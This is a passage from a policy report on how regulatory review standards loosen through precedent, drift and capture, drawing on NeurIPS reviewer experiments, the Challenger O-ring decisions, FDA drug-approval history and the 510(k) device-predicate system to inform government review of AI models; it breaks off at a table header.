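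An agency can also stop its standard from loosening by distinguishing a bad approval from the current case or by overruling it. If critics could always cite the strictest past refusal, the standard would instead become too strict, by the same amounts. Loosening seems more likely, because refused applicants usually have more reason than anyone else to search the record.

Averaging works only if each reviewer forms an independent view before looking at the others' decisions. If the second reviewer copies the first, and the third applies the average of those two identical thresholds, the threshold stays where the first reviewer put it, and a hundred decisions would contain no more information than one. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the reviewers share.

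When reviews are secret, the ratchet favors established companies. A company that has been through ten secret reviews can cite the most lenient of its own ten approvals, which on average gives it a bar 1.5*s* below the intended one, while a newcomer has no approvals to cite. This advantage would exist even if every reviewer were neutral, and showing a framework only to selected companies, as US officials did in August, could add to it.

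### How much reviewers vary

How much this matters depends on the size of *s*. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to measure how much reviewers disagree.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees in the 2014 experiment disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and would have disagreed on 35% if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many of the disagreements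 were close calls, and counting borderline verdicts as agreement lowers the 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite verdicts.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences in scores came from. On a ten-point scale, the variance was 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for each reviewer's general strictness, and 1.27 for personal opinion of the particular paper. The last two together give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points for agreed quality. Averaging three reviewers' scores would reduce the 1.2 points to about 0.7.

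If authors could demand acceptance by citing the weakest paper ever accepted, the standard would ratchet down sharply. Under the model's assumptions, with an *s* of 0.7 points, a conference that meant to accept the best 23% of papers would be accepting about 59% after 10 decisions and 80% after 100.

Safety reviewers may well agree more than NeurIPS reviewers do, because novelty and interest are partly matters of taste, while a hacking test produces a number. A closer comparison is the conference's ethics review, in which reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns so that specialists could look at them. In effect, the reviewers were applying an unwritten threshold for which papers needed ethics review. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found only 3 papers on both lists. Chance alone would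 have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but most flags depended on who read them.

Agreement doesn't prove that a criterion is good either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly but still choose badly.

### Drift and the Challenger O-rings

The ratchet depends on applicants citing old approvals, but criteria can also drift without them when people keep the written standard and gradually change what they accept under it. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind the launch, and her 1996 book popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster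 Became a Case Study* recounts.

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked steel segments. At each joint, a main rubber O-ring and a backup ring kept burning gas from escaping, and a layer of putty shielded the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The acceptable amount of erosion was therefore zero. NASA's written requirements also called for a shuttle that could survive the failure of a part like this seal.

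| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | The next flight, after a readiness review that did not consider the erosion |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of main rings in two joints | Possible erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed main rings and, for the first time, heat had reached a backup ring | A possible repeat, which Thiokol called "not desirable but is acceptable" |
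| 51-B, April 1985 | A main ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had eroded by 0.032 inches | More flights, under a launch restriction that a manager waived each time |

The 0.090-inch figure came from Thiokol's calculation of the worst possible erosion. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so the company had a margin of about 5%. Flight 51-B then produced nearly twice the calculated maximum. Engineers explained that the calculation held only for a ring that sealed, and this one had not. They blamed a leak test that was too weak to reveal the bad seal, and called for a stronger test on later flights. Like the earlier explanations, this one gave managers a technical reason to keep flying.

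The backup ring's status changed in a similar way. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting on it, because tests showed that the joint could open too far for it to seal. The boosters therefore no longer met the written requirement, so officials waived it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Yet in February 1985 a top-level review described the erosion as an acceptable risk, partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring.

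After the 51-B damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a formal launch constraint. NASA defined this to mean that engineers had to resolve the problem or show that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. A member of the commission suggested to him that "as the experience went up, your criteria for, say, flight went up too". Mulloy agreed that this was true for the ring that had never sealed. NASA had a written stopping rule by then, but it had little effect because the person who imposed it could also waive it.

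Challenger launched for the last time with the joint at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers had compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and seen no pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with ring damage would have been about 1 in 300.

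Investigators disagreed about what the people involved had believed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared their decisions to Russian roulette, because they took each safe return as a reason to lower the standard a little. Vaughan rejected the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced them it was safe to fly. There is evidence for both views. The commission published a July 1985 memo by Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warning that a joint failure could cost lives, so not everyone was convinced. But the managers who approved the flights had calculations and test results that they seem to have trusted.

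In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the same events, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not cause alarm. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by one with little or no damage. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repeated pattern as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, and the 18-page analysis of flight 51-C had shrunk to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top level. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after its engineers had come over the years to accept pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank.

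A first decision that leads to no obvious failure, Vaughan writes, "sets a precedent upon which future decisions are based". Reviewers whose standards are drifting can therefore believe they are following precedent. In March 1984, NASA's reviewers accepted possible erosion of up to 0.090 inches on the next flight and wrote down their reasons. The top-level review in February 1985 cited that decision but included no detailed analysis of the new damage, although hot gas had by then got past main rings. Reviewers who were properly following precedent would have explained why the earlier reasons still applied. An observer can look for accepted values that move in one direction while the official wording stays the same, for waivers that become routine, and for reviewers who defend a result as "within our experience". Because each step is small, comparing the latest decision with the original standard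 may expose drift that comparing it with the previous decision would rarely show.

### Capture

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought companies would try to use the government's powers to ban, tax, subsidise and license to their own advantage, for example by having the state keep out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although people now identify his article with the idea.

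Stigler proposed to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this much too easy. Every regulation leaves someone better off, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that someone could prove the claim wrong;
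- that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

A motive isn't enough to prove capture, just as a son's quarrel with his father isn't enough to convict him of his father's murder. Benefit to the industry isn't enough either, because it could come from "bureaucratic drift, coincidence, or mistakes". Carpenter and Moss accept that their requirements may cause researchers to miss some real cases. This is a serious drawback, because companies seldom write down that they intend to harm the public. But without proof of intent, it would be hard to distinguish a captured agency from an honest one that happened to agree with a company.

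Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies make a review less strict, whereas Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that shut out competitors. Large developers could capture an AI review in either way, by obtaining lenient verdicts for themselves or by securing procedures that small rivals could not afford.

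Cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the people they regulate, is the hardest form of capture to detect. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

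By their standard, nobody has shown that AI companies captured the US review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had an obvious commercial motive, and commenting on a draft of the framework gave them an opportunity. A critic would still need to show that officials changed a provision at a company's request and that the change made the public worse off.

Without written criteria, it is harder to tell whether a review serves the public or the industry. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed to define the public interest, then looking for policies that serve an industry instead. The June executive order is not a statute, and it lists innovation and security as aims without ranking them, so either a lenient or a strict verdict could serve one of them. A company that wants leniency then only needs to persuade an official to see the case its way, not to break a rule.

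### Telling them apart

Suppose an agency approves four AI models in two years, with safeguards that block 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% of dangerous requests. Developers may have cited increasingly lenient precedents or pressed for a lower standard. Reviewers may have compared each model with the last and found the difference too small to matter. More innocently, reviewers may have learned that the test counted harmless answers as dangerous, or the threshold may have been 90% all along and developers built closer to it.

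When decisions are secret, outsiders may not know the four percentages, just as they do not know which test results officials accepted for GPT-5.6. The mechanisms can also work together. A company could submit an unusually safe product first, win a favourable ruling on a general point, and later cite that ruling for a riskier product. Or it could lobby for a single waiver that officials then repeat out of habit.

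Some observations would help to separate them:

- Reviewers' written reasons, dated before the verdict, would be evidence of precedent if they cite earlier decisions and explain any departure from them.
- An agency could give an old case to its current reviewers with the names and dates removed. If they approve what their predecessors refused on the same evidence, the bar has probably moved. If the files contain no decision to move it, drift is the likeliest explanation.
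- A sample of cases could go to two separate teams, as at NeurIPS, to measure *s*. The gap between two reviewers' bars has a standard deviation of about 1.4*s*, so a single company that got a bar *s* lower than its rival may just have been lucky.
- If well-connected companies repeatedly get easier verdicts for the same results, the cause could be capture or merely better knowledge of past approvals. Giving every applicant the past decisions would remove the second cause, and any remaining gap would be stronger evidence of capture.
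- Drafts and letters could show whether a company asked for a lower bar, whether officials had evidence that it would harm the public, and whether they lowered it anyway.

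## How did drug review come by a definite test?

The United States began reviewing drugs in 1938 under an undefined standard and had a detailed written test by 1970. The public record shows how officials judged drugs before the test existed, who wrote it, and how well it has held up since.

### Sixty days to object

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people, according to *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, a history from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No law had required the manufacturer to test it. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938), which required companies to report their safety tests to the government before selling a new drug.

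The Act did not define "safe". Officials could refuse a drug if the company had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the results did not show that the drug was safe. The burden of proof was therefore on the company, but the FDA had to work out which tests were adequate. The timetable favoured the company, because an application took effect on the sixtieth day and the drug could be sold unless officials objected or postponed it. They could postpone it only until 180 days after filing.

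On September 12, 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that West Germans could buy without a prescription. The application included very favorable European reports and looked routine, so the FDA gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey (Warsh, 2018). Seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed every new drug application in the country, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), an article by Washington's public broadcaster, WETA.

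Kelsey worked with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and all three found problems. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes mistranslated German documents, animal tests that revealed little because animals absorb thalidomide poorly, and doctors' reports that read like advertising testimonials. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

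As the 60 days ran out, Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete. That kept it from taking effect, and the 60 days started again when the company sent more material. She rejected the second set of studies too. Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though she had no evidence yet that it was dangerous. In February 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. She began asking for evidence that it would not harm a fetus, and Merrell had none. That November, German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

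A different reviewer might well have approved the drug. Canadian officials let Merrell sell it from April 1961, and more than a hundred Canadian children were born with thalidomide injuries. But the vague standard also helped Kelsey. If Congress had listed the required tests in 1938, it would probably have left out tests for effects on a fetus, which companies did not routinely run. Merrell could then have insisted on approval after completing the listed tests.

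Kelsey could not keep the drug out of the country altogether. The 1938 Act exempted drugs intended only for investigation by qualified experts, and Merrell used the exemption to supply more than a thousand American doctors.

### What counted as "substantial evidence"

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. From then on the FDA had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because a reviewer had not objected. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, a requirement that owed much to Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, according to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. Requiring this proof would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

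The new law, *Public Law 87-781* (U.S. Congress, 1962), required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. It defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that would let such experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label promises. This ruled out testimonials, but the law did not specify what made an investigation adequate or well controlled.

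The FDA took almost seven years to publish a detailed answer, in a regulation issued in September 1969. A federal court struck it down in January 1970 because the agency had not let the public comment first. The FDA then invited comments and issued a new version in May.

Much of the 1970 regulation survives in the current rules, which the law firm Arnold & Porter summarises in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). A study needs a clear protocol, a suitable control group, reliable measurements and sound analysis. Investigators must choose patients and assign them to treatments in ways that limit bias. The 1970 regulation excluded isolated case reports and doctors' general experience. It did not set a minimum benefit or a number of trials, so reviewers still had to judge how much evidence was enough.

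### Testing drugs that were already on sale

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* gives their number as more than 3,400. Congress gave the makers two years to gather evidence. The FDA didn't begin a systematic review until April 1966, when its new commissioner, James Goddard, turned to the National Research Council, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*.

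The council appointed 30 panels of six experts. The panels reviewed the claims on each drug's label, using published research, FDA files, company material and their own clinical judgment. They rated each claim on a scale from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

The Supreme Court later said the panels had reviewed about 16,500 claims for 4,000 drugs. The panels found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims, and only 434 drugs had support for every use on the label. For several categories of heart and circulation drugs, the experts found no well-designed controlled trials.

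Many companies had never run a proper trial, because nobody had required one, so these results do not mean that 70% of the claims were false. The FDA's final decisions were more favourable. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, or 31%, ineffective, with 167 still undecided. A product could lose some of its claims and stay on sale, and companies had had time to run new trials.

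Manufacturers fought the withdrawals in court. Upjohn had sold Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, since 1957, and argued that its wide use by doctors was itself substantial evidence. In *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970), a federal appeals court held that commercial success and doctors' acceptance were not enough. Upjohn, like NASA with the O-rings, had treated years of use without an obvious disaster as a substitute for a test.

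In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the 1970 regulation and let the FDA withdraw a drug without a hearing when the company's evidence plainly failed to meet the regulation's requirements. Otherwise, the agency might have had to hold hundreds of hearings on drugs without proper trials. The Court still gave Hynson a hearing because the company had submitted studies that might qualify. In a companion case, the maker of citrus bioflavonoid drugs lost; the Court noted that it had offered no adequate and well-controlled studies. From 1973, then, a company could find out in advance what kind of evidence it needed, and courts would enforce that requirement.

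### From two trials to one

The 1962 law referred to "investigations" in the plural, which the FDA generally took to mean at least two trials, according to its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works or results for a related disease.

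The usual statistical test gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. With two independent trials, the drug must be lucky twice, and the chance falls to about 0.06%. But the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among approvals, one trial | Useless drugs among approvals, two trials |
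|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

A second trial matters much more for drugs that are unlikely to work than for drugs that are likely to. It also leads to more drugs being wrongly refused, because 19% of effective drugs would fail at least one of two trials, compared with 10% for a single trial.

Single-trial approvals became common long before the FDA made them its default. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) found that, among drugs approved from 2005 to 2012, 74 of 201 approved uses (37%) rested on one pivotal trial, a trial meant to prove effectiveness. A later study by some of the same researchers found that the share of approved uses with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. In 2020, more than half of 49 new medicines had just one, according to BioPharma Dive,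 a trade publication. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 had most often relied on one study, though this count was not limited to pivotal trials.

Some of this change may be harmless, because more of the new drugs treat cancer or rare diseases, for which a second trial can be slow or unethical. The best-known dispute, however, involved a drug with two trials, Biogen's Alzheimer's treatment aducanumab. The trials had identical designs, and Biogen stopped both in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but showed no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was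 uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by another route, accelerated approval, which allows a company to show an effect on a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Officials had not changed the written test, but they had switched to an easier one after the evidence fell short of the first. Three advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later called the process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen, which gave up the drug in 2024.

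If Biogen had run only the successful trial, the FDA would have seen a positive result, supported by a plausible mechanism and a clear effect on amyloid. The failed trial was the main reason for doubt.

In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that drug developers now understand much better how their products work, so they test substances at random less often. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and point out that a second trial offers no protection if both use a poor control group or a dubious measure of success. Their best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because of its effect on blood counts. National death rates from the disease later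 fell sharply.

Critics objected to both the policy and the way the FDA made it. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the agency of choosing its standards on "political, personal and scientific whims". In *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), the trade publication BioCentury questioned how new the policy was, comparing the agency's officials to the Molière character who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life.

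The change of default could still matter. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think the FDA may now have to justify demanding a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify omitting one. In June the agency issued draft guidance that would allow a weaker statistical result when there is already good reason to expect a drug to work. It also warned that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when there isn't. This fits the arithmetic in the table, but someone has to estimate how likely the drug was to work before the trial, and the applicant will want a high estimate. Counting two trials required no such judgment, so the policy moves drug review back from something like a rule toward a standard.

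The draft is not binding, and both officials behind the policy have left their posts. Comments closed on September 22, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The same article reports that the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The European agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the FDA had an acting commissioner again as of December 1, so it is unclear who will settle the final version.

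### The FDA's reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA is strict because its power depends on its standing with scientists, doctors, politicians, patients and companies, and its officials act to protect that standing. Kelsey became a national hero in 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. After that, the agency would have lost its image as the public's protector if it had approved a harmful drug.

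Carpenter also shows that FDA reviewers were already considering effectiveness before 1962, while the law still mentioned only safety. They did so because nobody can say whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing what it does for the patient. On this account, the 1962 amendments partly codified what reviewers had worked out case by case.

Concern for reputation can also make an agency more lenient. In the late 1980s AIDS activists accused the FDA of letting patients die while it waited for more data, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval. Patient groups later pressed the FDA to approve aducanumab while many scientists opposed approval, so either decision would have hurt its reputation with one of those groups. Carpenter's theory therefore predicts little unless we know in advance whose opinion officials care about most. It better explains why the FDA was strict after thalidomide,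 when nearly all its audiences wanted the same thing.

### What the late definition cost

Congress, the FDA and the courts deliberately wrote the test for approving drugs after a poisoning, a near miss and a long fight with manufacturers. Reviewers' habits also contributed to it, but it did not emerge from precedent, drift or capture alone.

Precedent explains more of the later loosening. Congress permitted single-trial approvals in 1997, and the FDA's 1998 guidance gave examples that companies could cite. There are also signs of drift, since officials seem never to have decided that the share of approvals with two trials should fall from 81% to 53%. Capture is harder to show. Aducanumab is the closest case, but the FDA's close cooperation with Biogen does not prove that the company caused the approval, which patients were also demanding. Outsiders can use numbers to debate these explanations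 because the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs. Nobody can make a similar count for the AI models that US officials reviewed in 2026.

Because the definition came late, Americans spent years buying at least 1,051 products that the FDA eventually found ineffective. Some patients will have taken them instead of something that worked, though no one has a reliable estimate of the harm. Removing the products was slow because their makers had sales to defend. Panalba stayed on the market for more than seven years after Congress required proof that drugs worked. In 1972 a court ordered the FDA to speed up its review of the older drugs, and 12 years later the agency still had to decide on 167 products.

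On the other hand, the 2,225 products that proved effective reached patients without waiting for trials that might have taken years. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than they saved. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962. Even if Peltzman was right, he was objecting to how much proof Congress demanded, which does not justify leaving companies to guess from 1962 to 1970 what would count as proof.

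## What happened when medical devices were judged by earlier devices?

Congress made drug companies prove that their older products worked, but it let older medical devices serve as the standard for new ones. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer could sell most new devices by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Nobody had to show that the predicate was safe. The fifty years since show how a review can develop when it relies on precedent and has few ways to discard a bad one.

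### How officials defined "substantially equivalent"

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into low-risk products such as toothbrushes (class I), moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps (class II) and high-risk ones such as pacemakers (class III). Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, which requires evidence from patients. For most other devices, section 510(k) of the food and drug law only required manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling them. The FDA "cleared" a device if it was substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate.

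The law did not define "substantially equivalent." A House committee wrote in its report on the bill that it meant copies of existing devices and variations that made no difference to safety. A device with a new material, design or energy source was supposed to go into class III. FDA reviewers interpreted the term more broadly, and in 1986 the agency published guidance that turned their practice into a series of questions. A device with a new design could now count as equivalent if the change raised no new types of safety question and data showed that the device performed as well as the earlier one. This standard was looser than the one the committee had described, but Congress wrote much the same test into law in 1990.

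The 1976 law also called for mandatory performance standards for class II devices, which would have set fixed requirements, like the minimum tread depth for tyres. Each standard needed a long rulemaking with several rounds of public notice, and there were hundreds of types of device. The delay kept no products off the market, because reviewers could clear devices without the standards. The FDA had written hardly any standards by 1990, when Congress let it use "special controls" instead, such as guidance documents or patient follow-up.

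### The clearance of a metal hip

The FDA still asks much the same questions, which it sets out in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). The manufacturer proposes a predicate, usually a device sold before May 28, 1976, or one the FDA has cleared since. The reviewer checks that the new device has the same intended use and then looks for significant changes in materials, design, energy source or other features. If a change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the device is not equivalent and can't be cleared this way. Otherwise the reviewer decides whether the manufacturer's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. These data often come from laboratory tests alone.

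In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, without requiring a clinical study. It had the same intended use as earlier hips. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from a society for regulatory specialists, the FDA found the hip equivalent because of its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each feature resembled one in an earlier device, although the ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three. Critics call this a "split predicate". The comparison is weak for a joint because wear depends on how the parts work together.

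Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed an unusually high number of repeat operations. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat operations at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*). DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide the next year.

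Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. At the registry's rates, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have had about 26 repeat operations for the ASR XL after five years and about 6 for other hips, a difference that would be hard to miss. But few manufacturers would run a five-year trial before selling a hip. The Australian registry showed a difference after nine months, but a registry can draw on many more patients than a trial.

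As a class III device, the ASR XL would normally have needed premarket approval, but the 1976 law temporarily let older types of class III device use the easier route until the FDA moved them to a lower class or required approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for ending this exception, but 19 types of class III device could still use it in December 2012. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

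### Where the chains began

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so each clearance may rest on a long chain of earlier comparisons. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with three metal hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hip implants.

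Surgeons implanted vaginal mesh, a synthetic net, to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place (prolapse). Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices to Mersilene Mesh, which the FDA cleared in 1985, and the ProteGen Sling, which it cleared in 1996. Surgeons had used Mersilene on hernias since 1954. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, Mersilene served as ProteGen's predicate, the earlier device it was judged against, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor.

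Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial in any of the 61 applications. For the 29 mesh products whose clearance and first randomised trial they could date, the trial appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. A later review of trials concluded that, compared with repair using the patient's own tissue, permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely to return but leads to more repeat operations and more bladder damage.

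In 2012 the FDA tried to get the missing evidence by issuing 119 orders for safety studies. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. The FDA moved prolapse mesh to class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

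Yet the same family of devices includes slings for urinary incontinence, and Heneghan's team accepts that evidence suggests some of these are safe and effective. A device can be good even if the earlier devices it was judged by were poor, but its similarity to them gives patients little reason to think so.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) examined every surgical mesh that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, whether for hernias or prolapse. The 77 meshes had 400 distinct ancestors, and 97% of them descended from six meshes sold before 1976. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Eleven of the ancestors had more than 100 descendants each, and the researchers found no public clinical data for any of the eleven. Several lacked the legally required summaries, so the FDA may have seen more evidence than the public can.

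Small differences can add up over seven generations. Suppose laboratory tests can't detect a 10% rise in a device's complication rate. If every generation were that much worse than the last, the rate would nearly double (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although each device would seem equivalent to its predicate. This is a worst case, since devices also improve from one generation to the next. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points to another way devices can drift from the original. Because the FDA never clearly defined "intended use", reviewers applied the term inconsistently, and over time the agency cleared greatly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. As with the shuttle's O-rings, a reviewer who compared each device only with its predicate might see nothing wrong.

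### Why a bad predicate stays valid

FDA reviewers can distinguish a new device from its predicate, the earlier device it is judged by, if they find that a change raises different safety questions. They have much less power to reject the predicate. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a recalled device usually remains a valid predicate. According to RAPS, Jeffrey Shuren, who led the FDA's device centre, told Bloomberg in 2012 that the agency had to accept such predicates, and he wanted Congress to change the law.

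Zargar and Carr could identify the predicates of 74 recent meshes. Of these meshes, 12 descended from at least one of three that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them, and the recalls did not cancel the later clearances.

This comes close to the ratchet in which the most lenient past approval governs. Standards have not fallen as fast as that model would allow, partly because applicants don't seem to search the whole record for the weakest device. The predicates that the recent meshes cited directly were only about four and a half years old on average. Reviewers can also ask for better data than their predecessors did, and a device must meet any special controls for its type. Practice can therefore get stricter while the legal minimum loosens,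 but a determined applicant can insist on the minimum.

The FDA can tighten the minimum only by reclassifying a whole type of device, as it did with prolapse mesh, or by requiring premarket approval for the type, as it did with metal hip implants. It made both decisions after many patients had been injured. An AI developer makes the same kind of comparison when it argues that a new model is no more dangerous than those already on sale. Officials who accept that argument would need a way to stop using a released model as a benchmark.

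### What recalls reveal about safety

Critics have used recalls to argue that comparison with earlier devices lets unsafe ones through. Zuckerman and colleagues studied the 113 most serious recalls of 2005 to 2009, in which the device had a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) by comparison, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Thirteen of those 80 were class III devices, which Congress had wanted to go through premarket approval.

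The 71% should be compared with the share of all devices that were cleared. Application figures for 2003 to 2007 in the same review imply that about 99% of newly authorised devices were cleared, not counting changes to devices that already had premarket approval. On that basis, cleared devices made up a smaller share of serious recalls than of new authorisations. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) made the comparison properly in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* by following 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017.

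| | Cleared by comparison | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
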